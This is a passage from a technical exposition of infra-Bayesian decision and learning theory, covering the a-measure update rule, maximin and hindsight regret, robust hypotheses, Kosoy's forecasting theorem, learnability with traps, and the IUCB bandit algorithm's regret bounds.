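Al-Najjar and Weinstein attack this with an example about sunk costs. Before the draw, the agent may pay S to raise the payoff on yellow from 0 to 1. If the ball isn't yellow, it then bets on red or black. Without the payment, the best plan is to bet on red, which is worth 1/3. With it, the best plan is to bet on black, which is worth 2/3 − S. An agent that keeps to its plans therefore pays and later bets on black if S is below 1/3, but doesn't pay and bets on red if S is higher. When it bets, any payment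 has already been made, and its information and available bets are the same in both cases. Siniscalchi points out that the cost is a distraction, because the best bets still differ when S = 0. He is right, but the agent's choice still depends on what yellow would have paid.

An agent can also change its beliefs to fit the plan. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed update rules that discard whichever distributions would cause a reversal. In the urn, dropping those that give black a probability below 1/6 is enough. After "not yellow", the remaining distributions give red and black each a probability of at least 1/3, so the agent has no reason to switch. Siniscalchi shares some of the critics' unease here. In an urn like his, with 30 red balls and at most 30 black ones, such a rule can leave the agent with a single precise distribution if yellow would have paid 1, and with its full range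 of uncertainty if yellow would have paid 0. Yet the agent has received the same information in both cases, and most theorists consider ambiguity a matter of information.

### The infra-Bayesian update

Infra-Bayesianism also keeps the agent to its plan, but it keeps every distribution and records what each one implied about the branches that did not happen. The basic object is an *a-measure*, short for affine measure. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, define it as a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ ≥ 0 is a scale and b ≥ 0 is an offset. Its value for a gamble f is

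$$\lambda\,\mu(f) + b,$$

where μ(f) is the expected value of f under μ, and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. An *infradistribution* is a set of a-measures, and its value for f, written E(f), is the lowest value that any of them gives. The full theory requires the set to be closed and convex, among other conditions, and to satisfy E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1, so that a gamble that always pays 0 is worth 0 and one that always pays 1 is worth 1. A credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every offset is 0.

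Let L be 1 if the observation is what the agent saw and 0 otherwise, and let g be the payoff on the branches that the observation rules out. The raw update is

$$(\lambda\mu,\ b)\ \mapsto\ \big(\lambda\mu L,\ \ b + \lambda\,\mu((1-L)g)\big).$$

The first part removes the weight that μ gave to the excluded branches. The second part adds the expected payoff from those branches to the offset. The result may no longer satisfy E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1, so the agent renormalises by replacing each value E(f) with

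$$\frac{E(f) - E(0)}{E(1) - E(0)}.$$

For the urn, L is 1 on red and black, and g is 1 because both tickets pay 1 on yellow. The distribution with parameter q becomes a measure that gives 1/3 to red and q to black, with an offset of 2/3 − q. The table shows the two extreme cases.

| Black balls | Weight on red | Weight on black | Offset | Value of a bet on black | Value of a bet on red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
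| None (q = 0) | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All 60 (q = 2/3) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A gamble that always pays 0 has a lowest value of 0, and one that always pays 1 has a value of 1 in every urn, so renormalising changes nothing here. The bet on black is worth 2/3 and the bet on red 1/3, as before the draw, so the agent keeps its ticket. Under ordinary conditioning, the urn without black balls gave the bet on black a value of 0. Here that urn's offset of 2/3 makes up for this, because yellow was most likely to pay in that urn.

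The same thing happens in general. Before renormalisation, the updated value of f is

$$\inf\big(\lambda\mu(Lf) + b + \lambda\mu((1-L)g)\big) = \inf\big(\lambda\mu(Lf + (1-L)g) + b\big),$$

which is the original value of the complete plan that pays f if the agent sees L and g otherwise. Renormalisation subtracts one constant from all values and divides them by another, so it leaves the ranking alone. After the observation, the agent ranks its remaining options just as it ranked the corresponding plans at the start.

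With a single distribution μ, the update reduces to Bayes' rule. The offset is then the constant μ((1−L)g), which is also the value of E(0), and E(1) exceeds it by μ(L). The formula gives

$$\frac{\mu(Lf) + \mu((1-L)g) - \mu((1-L)g)}{\mu(L)} = \frac{\mu(Lf)}{\mu(L)},$$

the ordinary conditional expectation, and g cancels. With several distributions the offsets differ, and no single subtraction can remove them all.

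An agent may also hold a prior over several infradistributions. The update then multiplies the weight of each by its E(1) − E(0), computed after the raw update. This difference measures how much the agent still has at stake under that hypothesis, and for an ordinary distribution it equals the probability of the observation. If the difference is zero, nothing the agent can still do affects its worst case under that hypothesis, and the hypothesis gets zero weight. If the difference is zero for every hypothesis, the update is undefined, like conditioning on an event of probability zero.

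### What the update costs

The updated belief depends on payoffs in branches that did not happen, and the urn shows how strongly. Let r be the payoff on red and k the payoff on black. If yellow would have paid 1, the updated value is the lowest value of

$$\tfrac13 r + qk + \tfrac23 - q = \tfrac13 r + \tfrac23 - q(1-k),$$

which occurs at q = 2/3 and equals r/3 + 2k/3. The agent now acts as if black had a probability of exactly 2/3. This matches maximum likelihood updating, which would keep only the urn without yellow balls. If yellow would have paid 0, the lowest value is r/3, at q = 0, and renormalisation turns it into r. The agent then acts as if it were certain that the ball is red.

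Neither is a sensible answer to what colour the ball is. The critics' demand that beliefs change only in response to facts therefore counts against this update as much as against Hanany and Klibanoff's. A more modest claim survives the criticism, that an updated infradistribution correctly summarises the initial plan for making choices. An agent that also has to report probabilities would need to condition its original credal set separately.

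The payoff g can also depend on the agent's own choices elsewhere. In the earlier dilation example, a ticket on heads costs 0.4, and the agent learns whether the coin agreed with an event of unknown probability q. To keep payoffs between 0 and 1, add 0.4 to each, so that buying pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails while declining pays 0.4. Suppose the coin and the event agree. If the agent would also have bought the ticket had they disagreed, then before renormalisation buying is worth

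$$\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(1-q) = \tfrac12$$

and declining is worth 0.2 at worst, so it buys. If it would have declined in the other branch, buying is worth 0.2 at worst and declining is worth 0.4, so it declines. Both patterns are stable, but only the first is the best plan. The update preserves a good plan once the agent has one, and the agent still has to find it by considering the branches together. A Bayesian, by contrast, can wait and solve only the branch that occurs, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein note can be exponentially simpler.

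Storing the updated belief is easier. Aryal and colleagues observe that the raw update is linear and so creates no new corners. Their agent, the first implementation of the theory, can therefore keep a finite list of a-measures and update each one separately.

### Do learning algorithms need it?

In an online discussion of infra-Bayesianism, a commenter suggested that imprecise probability could not give guarantees in uncomputable worlds until it was generalised enough to have a good update rule. Kosoy replied that such a rule was nice to have but that good learning algorithms seemed more important in practice. She said that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already given an equivalent rule in 1993, stated in terms of preferences, and that the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism was combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory. She also considered it unclear how general a practical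 agent's infradistributions need to be.

The structure of the learning problems supports her view. In a robust bandit, each round ends before the next choice, so the agent has no plan within a round to abandon. Kosoy's early regret bounds for such problems used an *upper confidence bound* algorithm, which tracks the hypotheses that the data have not ruled out and acts on the most favourable one. In a robust Markov decision process where nature chooses each transition separately, the credal set is rectangular and ordinary backward induction works. An agent can also fix a policy at the start of an episode and follow it to the end without updating its credal set. The infra-Bayesian update matters when an agent must revise its choices mid-task and its uncertainty links what happens on different branches.

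## What can be guaranteed when every model is incomplete?

A learner with incomplete models cannot be guaranteed to earn the best reward available, because its models may not determine what that reward is. Appel and Kosoy therefore set a target that depends only on the reward guaranteed by a true partial model.

### Robust hypotheses

In their setting, a learner plays T rounds. In each round it chooses an action a, observes an outcome o and collects a reward r(a, o) between 0 and 1. A robust hypothesis M maps each action a to a credal set M(a), while an environment θ gives a single distribution θ(h)(a) after each history h. The environment is *consistent* with M, and M is then true, if

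$$\theta(h)(a) \in M(a) \quad \text{for every history } h \text{ and action } a.$$

Nature can pick a different member of M(a) in every round, and its pick may depend on everything the learner has done so far. An action can also be a policy for a whole multi-step episode, in which case the outcome is everything that happens in the episode. The definition therefore covers episodic reinforcement learning as well as bandits.

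*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives an example in which nature's choice depends on the agent. There are two yes-or-no questions, and the answer to each is "yes" with probability one half. Omega, who is good at predicting both the true answers and the agent's, decides which question to ask. The agent can decline to bet. If it bets, it wins $1.10 for a correct answer and loses $1 for a wrong one. A Bayesian who sees no link between its own answers and Omega's choice expects to gain 5 cents per bet. But it has only a one in four chance of being right about both questions, so Omega can arrange for it to be wrong three quarters of the time, for an average loss of 47.5 cents. A robust hypothesis can leave Omega's choice open. The lowest expected value of either answer is then negative, so the agent declines to bet.

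### Worst-case value and maximin regret

The lowest expected reward of action a under M is the lower prevision of its reward:

$$f_M(a) = \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mu}[r(a,o)].$$

The worst-case value V(M) is the highest of these numbers over all actions. The maximin regret of a policy π is its largest possible shortfall from that value:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, M, T) = \max_{\theta \text{ consistent with } M} \big( T\,V(M) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\pi}[r_1 + \dots + r_T] \big).$$

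Suppose the true hypothesis is that arm 1 pays at least 0.6 on average and arm 2 at least 0.3, so V(M) is 0.6. A learner that always plays arm 1 earns at least 0.6 per round on average, so it has no maximin regret. If arm 1 actually pays 0.6 and arm 2 pays 0.8, this learner earns 0.2 less per round than it could, but maximin regret does not count that loss. A learner that always plays arm 2 would earn more in that case, but its maximin regret is 0.3T because the hypothesis also allows arm 2 to pay only 0.3.

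A learner with low maximin regret can still take advantage of a favorable environment. After 100 rounds on arm 2 at 0.8, it is 20 ahead of the benchmark of 0.6 per round. If nature then cuts the reward to 0.3, the learner can stay on that arm for another 66 rounds before its overall average falls below 0.6.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) describes the same problem as a zero-sum game in which the agent chooses an arm and an adversary chooses a distribution from that arm's credal set. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* that a game's value is lower if the opponent can respond to the current action. Appel and Kosoy use this lower value as their benchmark. As in the earlier coin flip example, the learner then gains nothing by randomising, unless the hypothesis includes randomising as an action with its own credal set.

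### Comparison with the best policy in hindsight

The more familiar *hindsight regret* compares the learner with the best fixed policy against the moves that nature actually made. Let V(μ, ν) be the expected reward in an episode where the learner follows policy μ and its opponent follows ν, and let V* be the most that the learner can secure against any opponent. Over K episodes the two measures are

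$$\max_\mu \sum_{k=1}^K \big( V(\mu,\nu_k) - V(\mu_k,\nu_k) \big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k=1}^K \big( V^* - V(\mu_k,\nu_k) \big).$$

Hindsight regret is never smaller than maximin regret, because the best policy in hindsight earns at least as much overall as the policy that guarantees V*. A learner with low hindsight regret therefore has low maximin regret too. In a bandit with a few arms, known algorithms achieve low hindsight regret even if nature reacts to the past, so the weaker maximin benchmark is unnecessary there.

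It becomes necessary when episodes are long. For a learner that cannot see its opponent's moves, the lower bound of Tian and colleagues on hindsight regret is of the order of

$$\min\big\{\sqrt{2^H K},\ K\big\},$$

where H is the number of steps in an episode. The regret grows in proportion to K until the number of episodes reaches the order of 2^H, which is about a trillion for H = 40.

The proof uses a combination lock. At each step the learner sees one of two states and picks one of two actions. A secret string of H bits, which stays the same in every episode, determines the right action in each state. The opponent also randomizes which state the right action leads to, so the next state looks like a coin flip whether or not the learner chose well. Only an unbroken run of right actions gives the learner a better chance of a reward at the end. The learner can do little except try combinations,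 while the best policy in hindsight opens the lock every time. Maximin regret avoids this problem because an opponent could also change the secret string in every episode. No learner could then expect to open the lock more than once in 2^H attempts, so V* is barely higher than the reward for failing.

A simpler game shows that the hindsight benchmark can also reward luck. In *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022), both players choose 0 or 1 at each of H steps, and the learner wins the episode if its last choice matches the opponent's. The opponent plays random bits, so no learner can win more than half the time on average. But if there are fewer than 2^(H−2) episodes, most of the opponent's opening sequences occur only once. A policy chosen in hindsight can use the opening to identify the episode and then play the matching final bit. It wins at least three quarters of the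 time on average, so every learner's average regret is at least a quarter of the number of episodes. With twelve steps and 1,000 episodes, that is at least 250 wins.

Hindsight regret can also be too weak a standard, because it holds nature's past moves fixed. Kosoy calls it a relatively "modest" goal in bandits, since it only considers the reward another arm would have given in each round as it stood. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, which copies the learner's last move, defecting gives a higher reward in each round taken on its own. A learner that minimises this kind of regret will therefore end up defecting almost always, although steady cooperation would earn more.

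Liu and colleagues proposed a benchmark between the two, the *empirical Nash value*. It is the most the learner could secure if the opponent, in each state, were limited to the choices it actually made there during the K episodes. The table applies all three benchmarks to the two arms from before. In the first case, the reward is always 0.6 for arm 1 and 0.8 for arm 2. In the second, the rewards alternate between those values and 0.9 for arm 1 and 0.3 for arm 2.

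| Payments | Worst-case value | Empirical Nash value | Best arm in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Alternating | 0.6 | 0.675 | 0.75 |

Playing arm 1 with probability 0.625 earns the value of 0.675 against either pair of payments. Against a fixed opponent, the empirical Nash value equals the hindsight benchmark. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) later improved the worst-case guarantee for this benchmark, but its algorithm is not computationally efficient.

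### Several true hypotheses

Several robust hypotheses can be true at once, whereas two complete models that make different predictions cannot. Suppose again that arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.6 and arm 2 a reward of 0.8, and that the learner's class contains four hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Minimum for arm 1 | Minimum for arm 2 | True? | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | yes | 0.6 |
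| B | 0.5 | 0.75 | yes | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.3 | no | 0.9 |

By the definition of maximin regret, a policy's expected total reward is at least

$$T\,V(M) - \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, M, T)$$

for every true M. If the regret is low for all four hypotheses, the learner therefore earns almost 0.75 per round, the highest worst-case value of any true one. It does not have to work out which hypotheses are true. Always playing arm 1 no longer suffices, because under B this policy can fall short by 0.25 per round. The low benchmark in the two-arm example thus reflects a lack of detail in the hypothesis, and a more informative true hypothesis would raise it.

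However, the guarantee covers only the hypotheses in the class, not what they imply together. Suppose arm 1 gives a reward of 1 on outcomes a and b and 0 on c, while arm 2 always gives 0.4. One true hypothesis is that a has probability at least 0.2, and another is that b has probability at least 0.3. Under either one alone, arm 2 has the higher worst-case expected reward, 0.4. Together they imply that arm 1 has an expected reward of at least 0.5. A learner that stays with arm 2 has no regret under either hypothesis, and the guarantee would rule out this behavior only if the class also contained their conjunction.

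### How much realizability remains

At least one robust hypothesis in the class must still be true for a regret bound to apply. If arm 1's average reward is 0.59, a hypothesis that puts the average at 0.6 or higher is false, and the regret bound for that hypothesis no longer applies. A designer can leave a margin for error by widening the credal sets, but this lowers the worst-case value. In the extreme, a vacuous hypothesis is always true but guarantees only the lowest possible reward. The hard part is therefore to include a true hypothesis that also guarantees something useful.

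*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows how badly an agent with low regret can behave if its true hypotheses are weak. It returns to the contrived policy that chooses the worse of two actions for as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1. Suppose, for example, that the agent loses 3 whenever it observes a 1 and another 1 whenever it chooses the worse action. Each hypothesis gives a range for the probability of observing a 1, whichever action the agent takes. If the range excludes certainty, the alternation soon ends and the agent stops choosing the worse action. If the range includes certainty, the worst case is a 1 in every round, which is a loss of 3 per round. Alternation is less harmful than that, because the agent loses an average of 2.5 per round, 1.5 from the observations and 1 from the worse action. The policy therefore has low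 regret under every hypothesis in the class, yet when the observations do keep alternating, it loses 2.5 per round when it could lose 1.5.

A more detailed hypothesis can remove such a fault without predicting the whole sequence. Suppose a 1 appears exactly in the rounds whose numbers are square-free, meaning that no square larger than 1 divides them. One true hypothesis is that every round divisible by 4 or 9 shows a 0. It leaves the other two thirds of the rounds open, so the best policy loses at most 2 per round under it. About 61% of numbers are square-free, so an agent that responded to this sequence with the worse action would lose 1.82 per round for the observations and 1 for the action. This total exceeds the best policy's maximum loss by 0.82 per round, so no agent with low regret behaves this way. The author considers it an open question whether a class small enough for an agent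 to handle can describe, in this much detail, every environment the agent is likely to meet.

The relaxation depends on where the credal sets enter the theory. In an online discussion, Pathak suggested keeping ordinary environments as the hypotheses, placing a credal set of priors over them, and having the learner minimise its highest expected regret over those priors. This is the usual Bayesian regret if the set contains a single prior, and the worst regret over the class of environments if it contains all priors. Another participant objected that the proposal does not address non-realizability, and Pathak agreed. Every prior in such a set is still a mixture of complete models, whereas a robust hypothesis leaves some of the environment's behaviour unspecified within a single model.

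### Forecasting with incomplete models

An earlier theorem, from *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017), gives a similar guarantee for prediction. It applies to an infinite sequence of observations and a countable set of incomplete models, each a convex set of probability distributions over whole sequences. The paper calls this setting "partially realizable" because the true distribution must belong to one of the models but can be any member of it, even one that an adversary picks in response to the forecasts.

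The theorem states that a single forecaster exists whose predictions converge, with probability one, to every true model in the set. Write F(x₁, …, xₙ) for the forecast after n observations and M(x₁, …, xₙ) for the set of distributions that M still allows. Then

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} d_n\big(F(x_1,\dots,x_n),\ M(x_1,\dots,x_n)\big) = 0.$$

The distance between two forecasts is the largest difference between the expected values they give to any one gamble of limited size and steepness. The distance from a forecast to a set is its distance to the nearest member. If every second bit repeats the one before it, the forecaster eventually gives each repetition a probability close to one, however complicated the other bits are.

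The proof treats the forecast as the prices in a prediction market. If the forecast lies outside a model's set, a hyperplane separates the two, as in the proof of the lower envelope theorem, and defines a bet at the current prices that is favourable under every distribution in the model. Kosoy assigns each model gamblers who make such bets, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that prices exist at which the gamblers as a group never make a net profit. This limits what any one gambler can win. If a model were true and the forecast kept falling outside its set, that model's gamblers would eventually exceed the limit, so the forecast has to converge to that set.

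Ordinary Bayesian predictors sometimes learn partial patterns too, but this is much harder to prove. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* cites a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane on Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian method that considers every computable hypothesis. They proved that if every even bit is 1, the method learns to predict those bits, whether or not the odd bits follow a computable rule. They left open what happens when each even bit is 1 only with some fixed probability.

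The 2017 theorem gives no rate of convergence and doesn't account for how much computation is needed. It also uses a weaker notion of distance than the classical theorem for Bayesian predictors, whose forecasts become reliable arbitrarily far ahead once they have learned the truth. Kosoy's forecasts become reliable only over a stretch of the future that the choice of distance sets in advance.

### Learnability and traps

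The forecasting theorem holds for any countable set of models, but no such result is possible for agents, because an agent's first actions can ruin its later prospects.

For an agent that acts indefinitely, a common approach is to give a reward n rounds in the future the weight (1 − γ)γⁿ, where γ is a number below 1. The weights sum to one, and the closer γ is to 1, the more time the agent has to explore. A class 𝓗 of robust hypotheses is *learnable* in the infra-Bayesian sense if there is a policy π_γ for each γ such that

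$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1} \mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi_\gamma, M) = 0 \quad \text{for every } M \in \mathcal{H}.$$

Here Reg_γ is the maximin regret with these weights, measured against the best policy for an agent that knows M. The learner's policy may depend on γ but not on which hypothesis is true. If the class is countable and a prior gives every hypothesis positive probability, a family of policies learns the class if and only if its average regret under the prior goes to zero.

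The standard example of an unlearnable class is the earlier pair of environments with heaven and hell swapped. Suppose heaven gives a reward of 1 in every round and hell gives 0. An agent that picks the right first move for one environment with probability p has a regret of about 1 − p there and about p in the other. These add up to about 1, so at least one is about a half or more, however close γ is to 1. Moving to robust hypotheses does not help, because an ordinary environment is a robust hypothesis whose credal sets each contain one distribution.

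One could replace the pair with a single robust hypothesis under which either action may lead to heaven or hell. This makes the class learnable, but only because the worst-case value falls to 0, which every policy achieves.

Positive results therefore need some assumption that rules out irreversible mistakes. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that classes of robust bandits are always learnable. The agent plays the arm with the highest average reward so far and tries the others less and less often. Nature may make a bad arm look good for a while, but once it lowers the rewards, the arm's average falls and the agent switches to another arm.

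The same source reports a theorem by Kosoy for environments with finitely many hidden states, where each pair of state and action has a credal set for the next state. A class of such hypotheses is learnable if the agent can get from any state to any other with probability one, whatever nature does within the credal sets. Heaven and hell fail this condition because the agent cannot leave either one. Many real-world situations also fail it, and the source's main example is death. Neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory explains well how an agent should act when it may face such traps.

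## Which regret bounds hold for repeated one-step decisions?

A learnable class of robust bandits can still take far too long to learn, and a regret bound shows how long. With k arms, known adversarial bandit algorithms keep regret to the order of √(kN) over N rounds, but that bound is no help when the arms form a continuum. Kosoy therefore asked what a learner can achieve with infinitely many arms when the robust hypotheses have a simple enough form.

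### Traffic lights

In Kosoy's main example, an algorithm sets the traffic lights of a small city once a day. One road runs from a residential district to the beach and another from the same district to the cinema. A third road crosses both. An arm is a choice of the green and red durations at the two crossings. The outcome is the number of trips on each road, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the reward is minus the total time that drivers spend at red lights. If a light is red for r seconds and green for g, a driver meets it on red with probability r/(r + g) and then waits r/2 on average, so the expected wait is

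$$\frac{r^2}{2(r+g)}.$$

The hypothesis has two unknown parameters. One is the average number of trips on the crossing road. The other is the average number of trips out of the district, which is treated as fixed because the residents want a steady amount of leisure. The hypothesis does not specify how they divide these trips between beach and cinema, which depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves.

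Suppose the district makes 0.6 trips a day on average, the crossing road carries 0.1, and every light must last at least 30 seconds. The table compares the expected total wait under two settings.

| Setting | Everyone goes to the beach | Everyone goes to the cinema |
|---|---|---|
| All lights last 30 seconds | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Beach traffic gets 60 seconds of green | 5.75 | 7.25 |

The second setting is better on beach days, but its worst case is worse. Setting all lights to 30 seconds is the maximin arm, and its wait of 6 is the benchmark for regret.

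Neither stochastic nor adversarial bandit theory covers this problem. Stochastic bandit theory assumes that each arm has a fixed reward distribution, but the split of drivers between beach and cinema can change daily. Adversarial bandit theory allows such changes, but with infinitely many arms it requires the reward to depend on the arm in some regular way, for example linearly. That may not hold here, because drivers might change their route abruptly once a light exceeds some duration. Kosoy calls the model extremely simplistic (it has no queues or jams), but it shows that the framework requires regularity in the set of possible responses, not in the response itself.

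### The linear setting

Kosoy's bounds rest on four assumptions. The first is that each credal set consists of all distributions whose mean outcome lies in some permitted region. This restriction is mild because, if there are finitely many outcomes, we can represent them as the corners of a simplex, and the mean is then the distribution itself.

Second, the permitted region is *affine*, meaning that equations, not inequalities, define it, apart from the limits of the outcome space. With three outcomes, the distributions form a triangle, and an affine credal set is a single point, a line segment running all the way across the triangle, or the whole triangle. The earlier credal set that gave a, b and c minimum probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 is not affine.

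Third, the reward is a convex function of the outcome and does not change too steeply with it. Fourth, the equations have the form

$$F(x, \theta, \bar y) = 0,$$

where x is the arm, θ the unknown parameters and ȳ the expected outcome. F is *bilinear* in θ and ȳ, which means that it is linear in each when the other is fixed. (An extra coordinate that always equals 1 takes care of constants.) In the traffic example, the two equations set the expected trips on the crossing road, and out of the district, equal to their parameters. F may depend on the arm in any continuous way. Ordinary stochastic linear bandits are the special case in which the outcome is the reward and the equation fixes its mean exactly.

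Kosoy's thesis, the longer version of the work, gives an example in which each credal set is a line segment in the triangle of probability distributions over three outcomes. The segment passes through the triangle's centre at an angle equal to the arm plus an unknown θ. One outcome has reward 1 and the other two have reward 0. If the segment passes through the rewarded outcome's corner, nature can choose the other end, where the reward never occurs. If the segment is parallel to the side opposite that corner, every point on it gives the reward a probability of one third. The learner has to find the arm that makes the segment parallel to that side.

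### Optimism between hypotheses, pessimism within them

Kosoy's algorithm, *imprecise upper confidence bound* or IUCB, keeps a confidence set of hypotheses that the data have not yet ruled out. Initially this is the whole class. Each cycle then has four steps:

1. Compute the worst-case value of every hypothesis in the confidence set and select the hypothesis with the highest.
2. Play the maximin arm of that hypothesis repeatedly and average the outcomes.
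3. Stop once the average is precise enough to shrink the confidence set substantially in some direction.
4. Discard the hypotheses that fit the average badly, and start again.

The third step determines when the cycle ends. After τ rounds, chance can move the average by an amount of order 1/√τ, so the algorithm allows a mismatch of η/√τ, where η is a constant that grows slowly with N. It ends the cycle when the mismatch for the worst-fitting hypothesis in the confidence set is at least 2(D + 1) times this tolerance, where D is the dimension of the parameter space. If that never happens, it plays the same arm to the end.

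The algorithm is therefore optimistic between hypotheses but pessimistic within each one. To see why it needs both, suppose arm 2 always pays 0.5, while arm 1 pays between 0.6 and 0.9 on average under hypothesis A and between 0.2 and 0.9 under hypothesis B. IUCB selects A because its worst-case value of 0.6 exceeds the 0.5 that arm 2 guarantees under B, so the learner tries arm 1. If the average reward stays at 0.6 or above, the learner has no regret, even if B is true. If it drops clearly below 0.6, the learner rules out A and moves to arm 2.

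A learner that was pessimistic about everything would value arm 1 at 0.2 and never try it, so if A were true, it would lose 0.1 per round forever. A learner that was optimistic about everything would value arm 1 at 0.9 under both hypotheses. If B were true and nature kept the reward at 0.2, this learner would keep playing arm 1 and lose 0.3 per round, because no observation can rule out a higher reward in later rounds.

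The proof follows the same reasoning. The true hypothesis stays in the confidence set with high probability, so the selected hypothesis has a worst-case value at least as high as the true one. If the average outcome is close to what the selected hypothesis allows, the average reward is close to that value or above it, because convexity ensures that the average reward is at least the reward of the average outcome. Otherwise, the cycle ends and the confidence set loses a constant fraction of its volume. This can happen only a limited number of times before the set is too thin for the remaining errors to matter.

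In the traffic example, the first hypothesis the learner selects has no traffic, which the first day's count contradicts. The confidence set then shrinks toward the two averages. The learner never finds out how the residents split their trips, but it does not need that information.

Appel and Kosoy point out a complication that does not arise with precise models. Suppose a true hypothesis implies that an arm yields at least 0.7, the arm actually yields 0.8, and the learner keeps predicting 0.9. The hypothesis allows this prediction, so it counts as perfectly accurate relative to the credal set, yet it overestimates the reward in every round. Appel and Kosoy's method therefore has to control overestimation separately.

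### The upper bound

For every true hypothesis in the class and every strategy of nature that it allows, Kosoy proves that IUCB's expected regret is at most of the order of

$$\frac{R}{S}\, D_Z^{2}\, D_W^{5/6} \sqrt{N} \;+\; D_Z^{2}\, C,$$

up to logarithmic factors. The average regret per round therefore falls like 1/√N, as in ordinary bandits. The table explains the other quantities and gives their values for another of Kosoy's examples, in which a doctor adjusts a patient's medicines every month. The patient has three symptoms. The probabilities of two of them follow known formulas with five unknown personal parameters, while the third symptom is unpredictable.

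| Quantity | Meaning | Value for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| D_Z | dimension of the parameter space | 10 |
| D_W | number of independent equations in each hypothesis | 5 |
| R | how unevenly the equations respond to the parameters (a generalised condition number) | at most 12 |
| S | sine of the smallest angle at which a credal set meets the boundary of the outcome space | 1 |
| C | difference between the highest and lowest reward | 2 |

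The number of arms does not appear in the regret bound because only arms that are optimal under some hypothesis matter, and these are no more varied than the hypotheses.

For the patient, the coefficient of √N is about 4,600 when R is 12, ignoring constants and logarithms. No learner can lose more than 2 per round, so the bound is informative only after about five million rounds, and the patient has one round a month. The theorem establishes the rate of learning, and actual regret may be far lower than the bound. The bound is loose partly because of how it depends on the dimensions. In a stochastic linear bandit with D dimensions, the formula gives D²√N, whereas the best algorithms achieve D√N. Appel and Kosoy later reduced the factor D_Z² to D_Z, and Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case.

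Regret can grow much more slowly if there is a *gap* between good and bad arms. In classical bandits, the gap is the difference in expected reward between the best arm and the next best. The robust version in Kosoy's thesis concerns pairs of hypotheses. Suppose a false hypothesis has at least as high a worst-case value as the true one, and its favourite arm is not optimal under the true one. The gap is at least g if, for every such pair, the expected outcomes that the two hypotheses allow for that arm are at least g apart. A bad choice then always produces evidence against the hypothesis behind it. With a gap, the regret of IUCB is at most of the order of

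$$\frac{R^2 D_Z^4 D_W^{5/3}}{S^2\, g}\,\ln N + D_Z^2 C,$$

again up to logarithmic factors in the other quantities. For a million rounds, √N is 1,000 and ln N is about 14.

This condition is demanding. It holds, for example, if the highest expected reward of every suboptimal arm is below the worst-case value of the best arm. If arm 1 guarantees 0.6 and arm 2 yields between 0.3 and 0.5, there is a gap. If nature can raise arm 2 to 0.8 for a while, this argument fails. Kosoy also applies the result to repeated zero-sum games with an unknown payoff matrix, where earlier bounds were of order √N. The coefficient in Kosoy's bound for these games contains the number of matrix cells raised to the power 17/3, which is already about 2,600 when each player has two actions.

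### Which parameters are unavoidable

Stochastic linear bandits are a special case, so their lower bounds carry over. Every learner has worst-case regret of at least order D_Z√N, so the √N factor and some dependence on the dimension are unavoidable. The thesis shows that the parameters R and S, which have no counterpart in the classical theory, are also necessary.

When R is large, some differences between hypotheses barely show in the outcomes. In Kosoy's example, the outcomes lie in a disc and the arms and hypotheses are directions in the plane. As a parameter λ grows, nearly every arm ends up with the same credal set whichever hypothesis is true, and that credal set permits a very poor reward. Only a shrinking range of arms, almost perpendicular to the true parameter vector, guarantees something better, and the learner gets almost no information from the other arms about where that range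 is. R is at most λ + 1 here, and when λ equals N^(3/2) the regret is proportional to N. So if a general bound is √N times some function of R, that function must grow at least as fast as the cube root of R.

S measures how steeply a credal set cuts the boundary of the outcome space. Suppose the possible mean outcomes form a disc of radius 1 and a credal set corresponds to a chord at distance d from the centre. The sine of the angle between the chord and the circle is then √(1 − d²), which is also half the chord's length. Moving the chord from d = 0.99 to d = 0.999 shortens each half from 0.14 to 0.04. When the chord meets the circle at a small angle, a small error in the parameters therefore produces a much larger error in the worst case.

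Many natural hypotheses avoid this problem. If there are finitely many outcomes and a hypothesis fixes the probability of one event, S is 1. If it fixes the probabilities of m logically independent events, S is at least 1/m. S is also 1 if the hypothesis fixes some of the conditional probabilities in a sequence, as in the patient example. Whether the regret has to depend on D_W is still open.

### Why inequalities are harder to learn

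A designer might most naturally write a partial hypothesis as an inequality, such as "this arm's average reward is at least c". Adversarial bandit algorithms can handle such hypotheses when there are few arms, but with many arms, hypotheses of this form can make learning extremely slow.

In one example, the arms are unit vectors x in D dimensions, the outcomes are vectors y of length at most 1, and the reward is the inner product x·y. Each hypothesis corresponds to one arm v, and under it the expected value of v·y is at least −½ whichever arm the learner plays. Arm v therefore guarantees an expected reward of at least −½, and no other arm guarantees as much.

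Nature can respond to any arm x with the outcome −(½ + ε)x. The reward is then −½ − ε, so the learner falls short of the benchmark by ε. This outcome violates the hypothesis for v only if

$$v \cdot x > \frac{1}{1+2\varepsilon},$$

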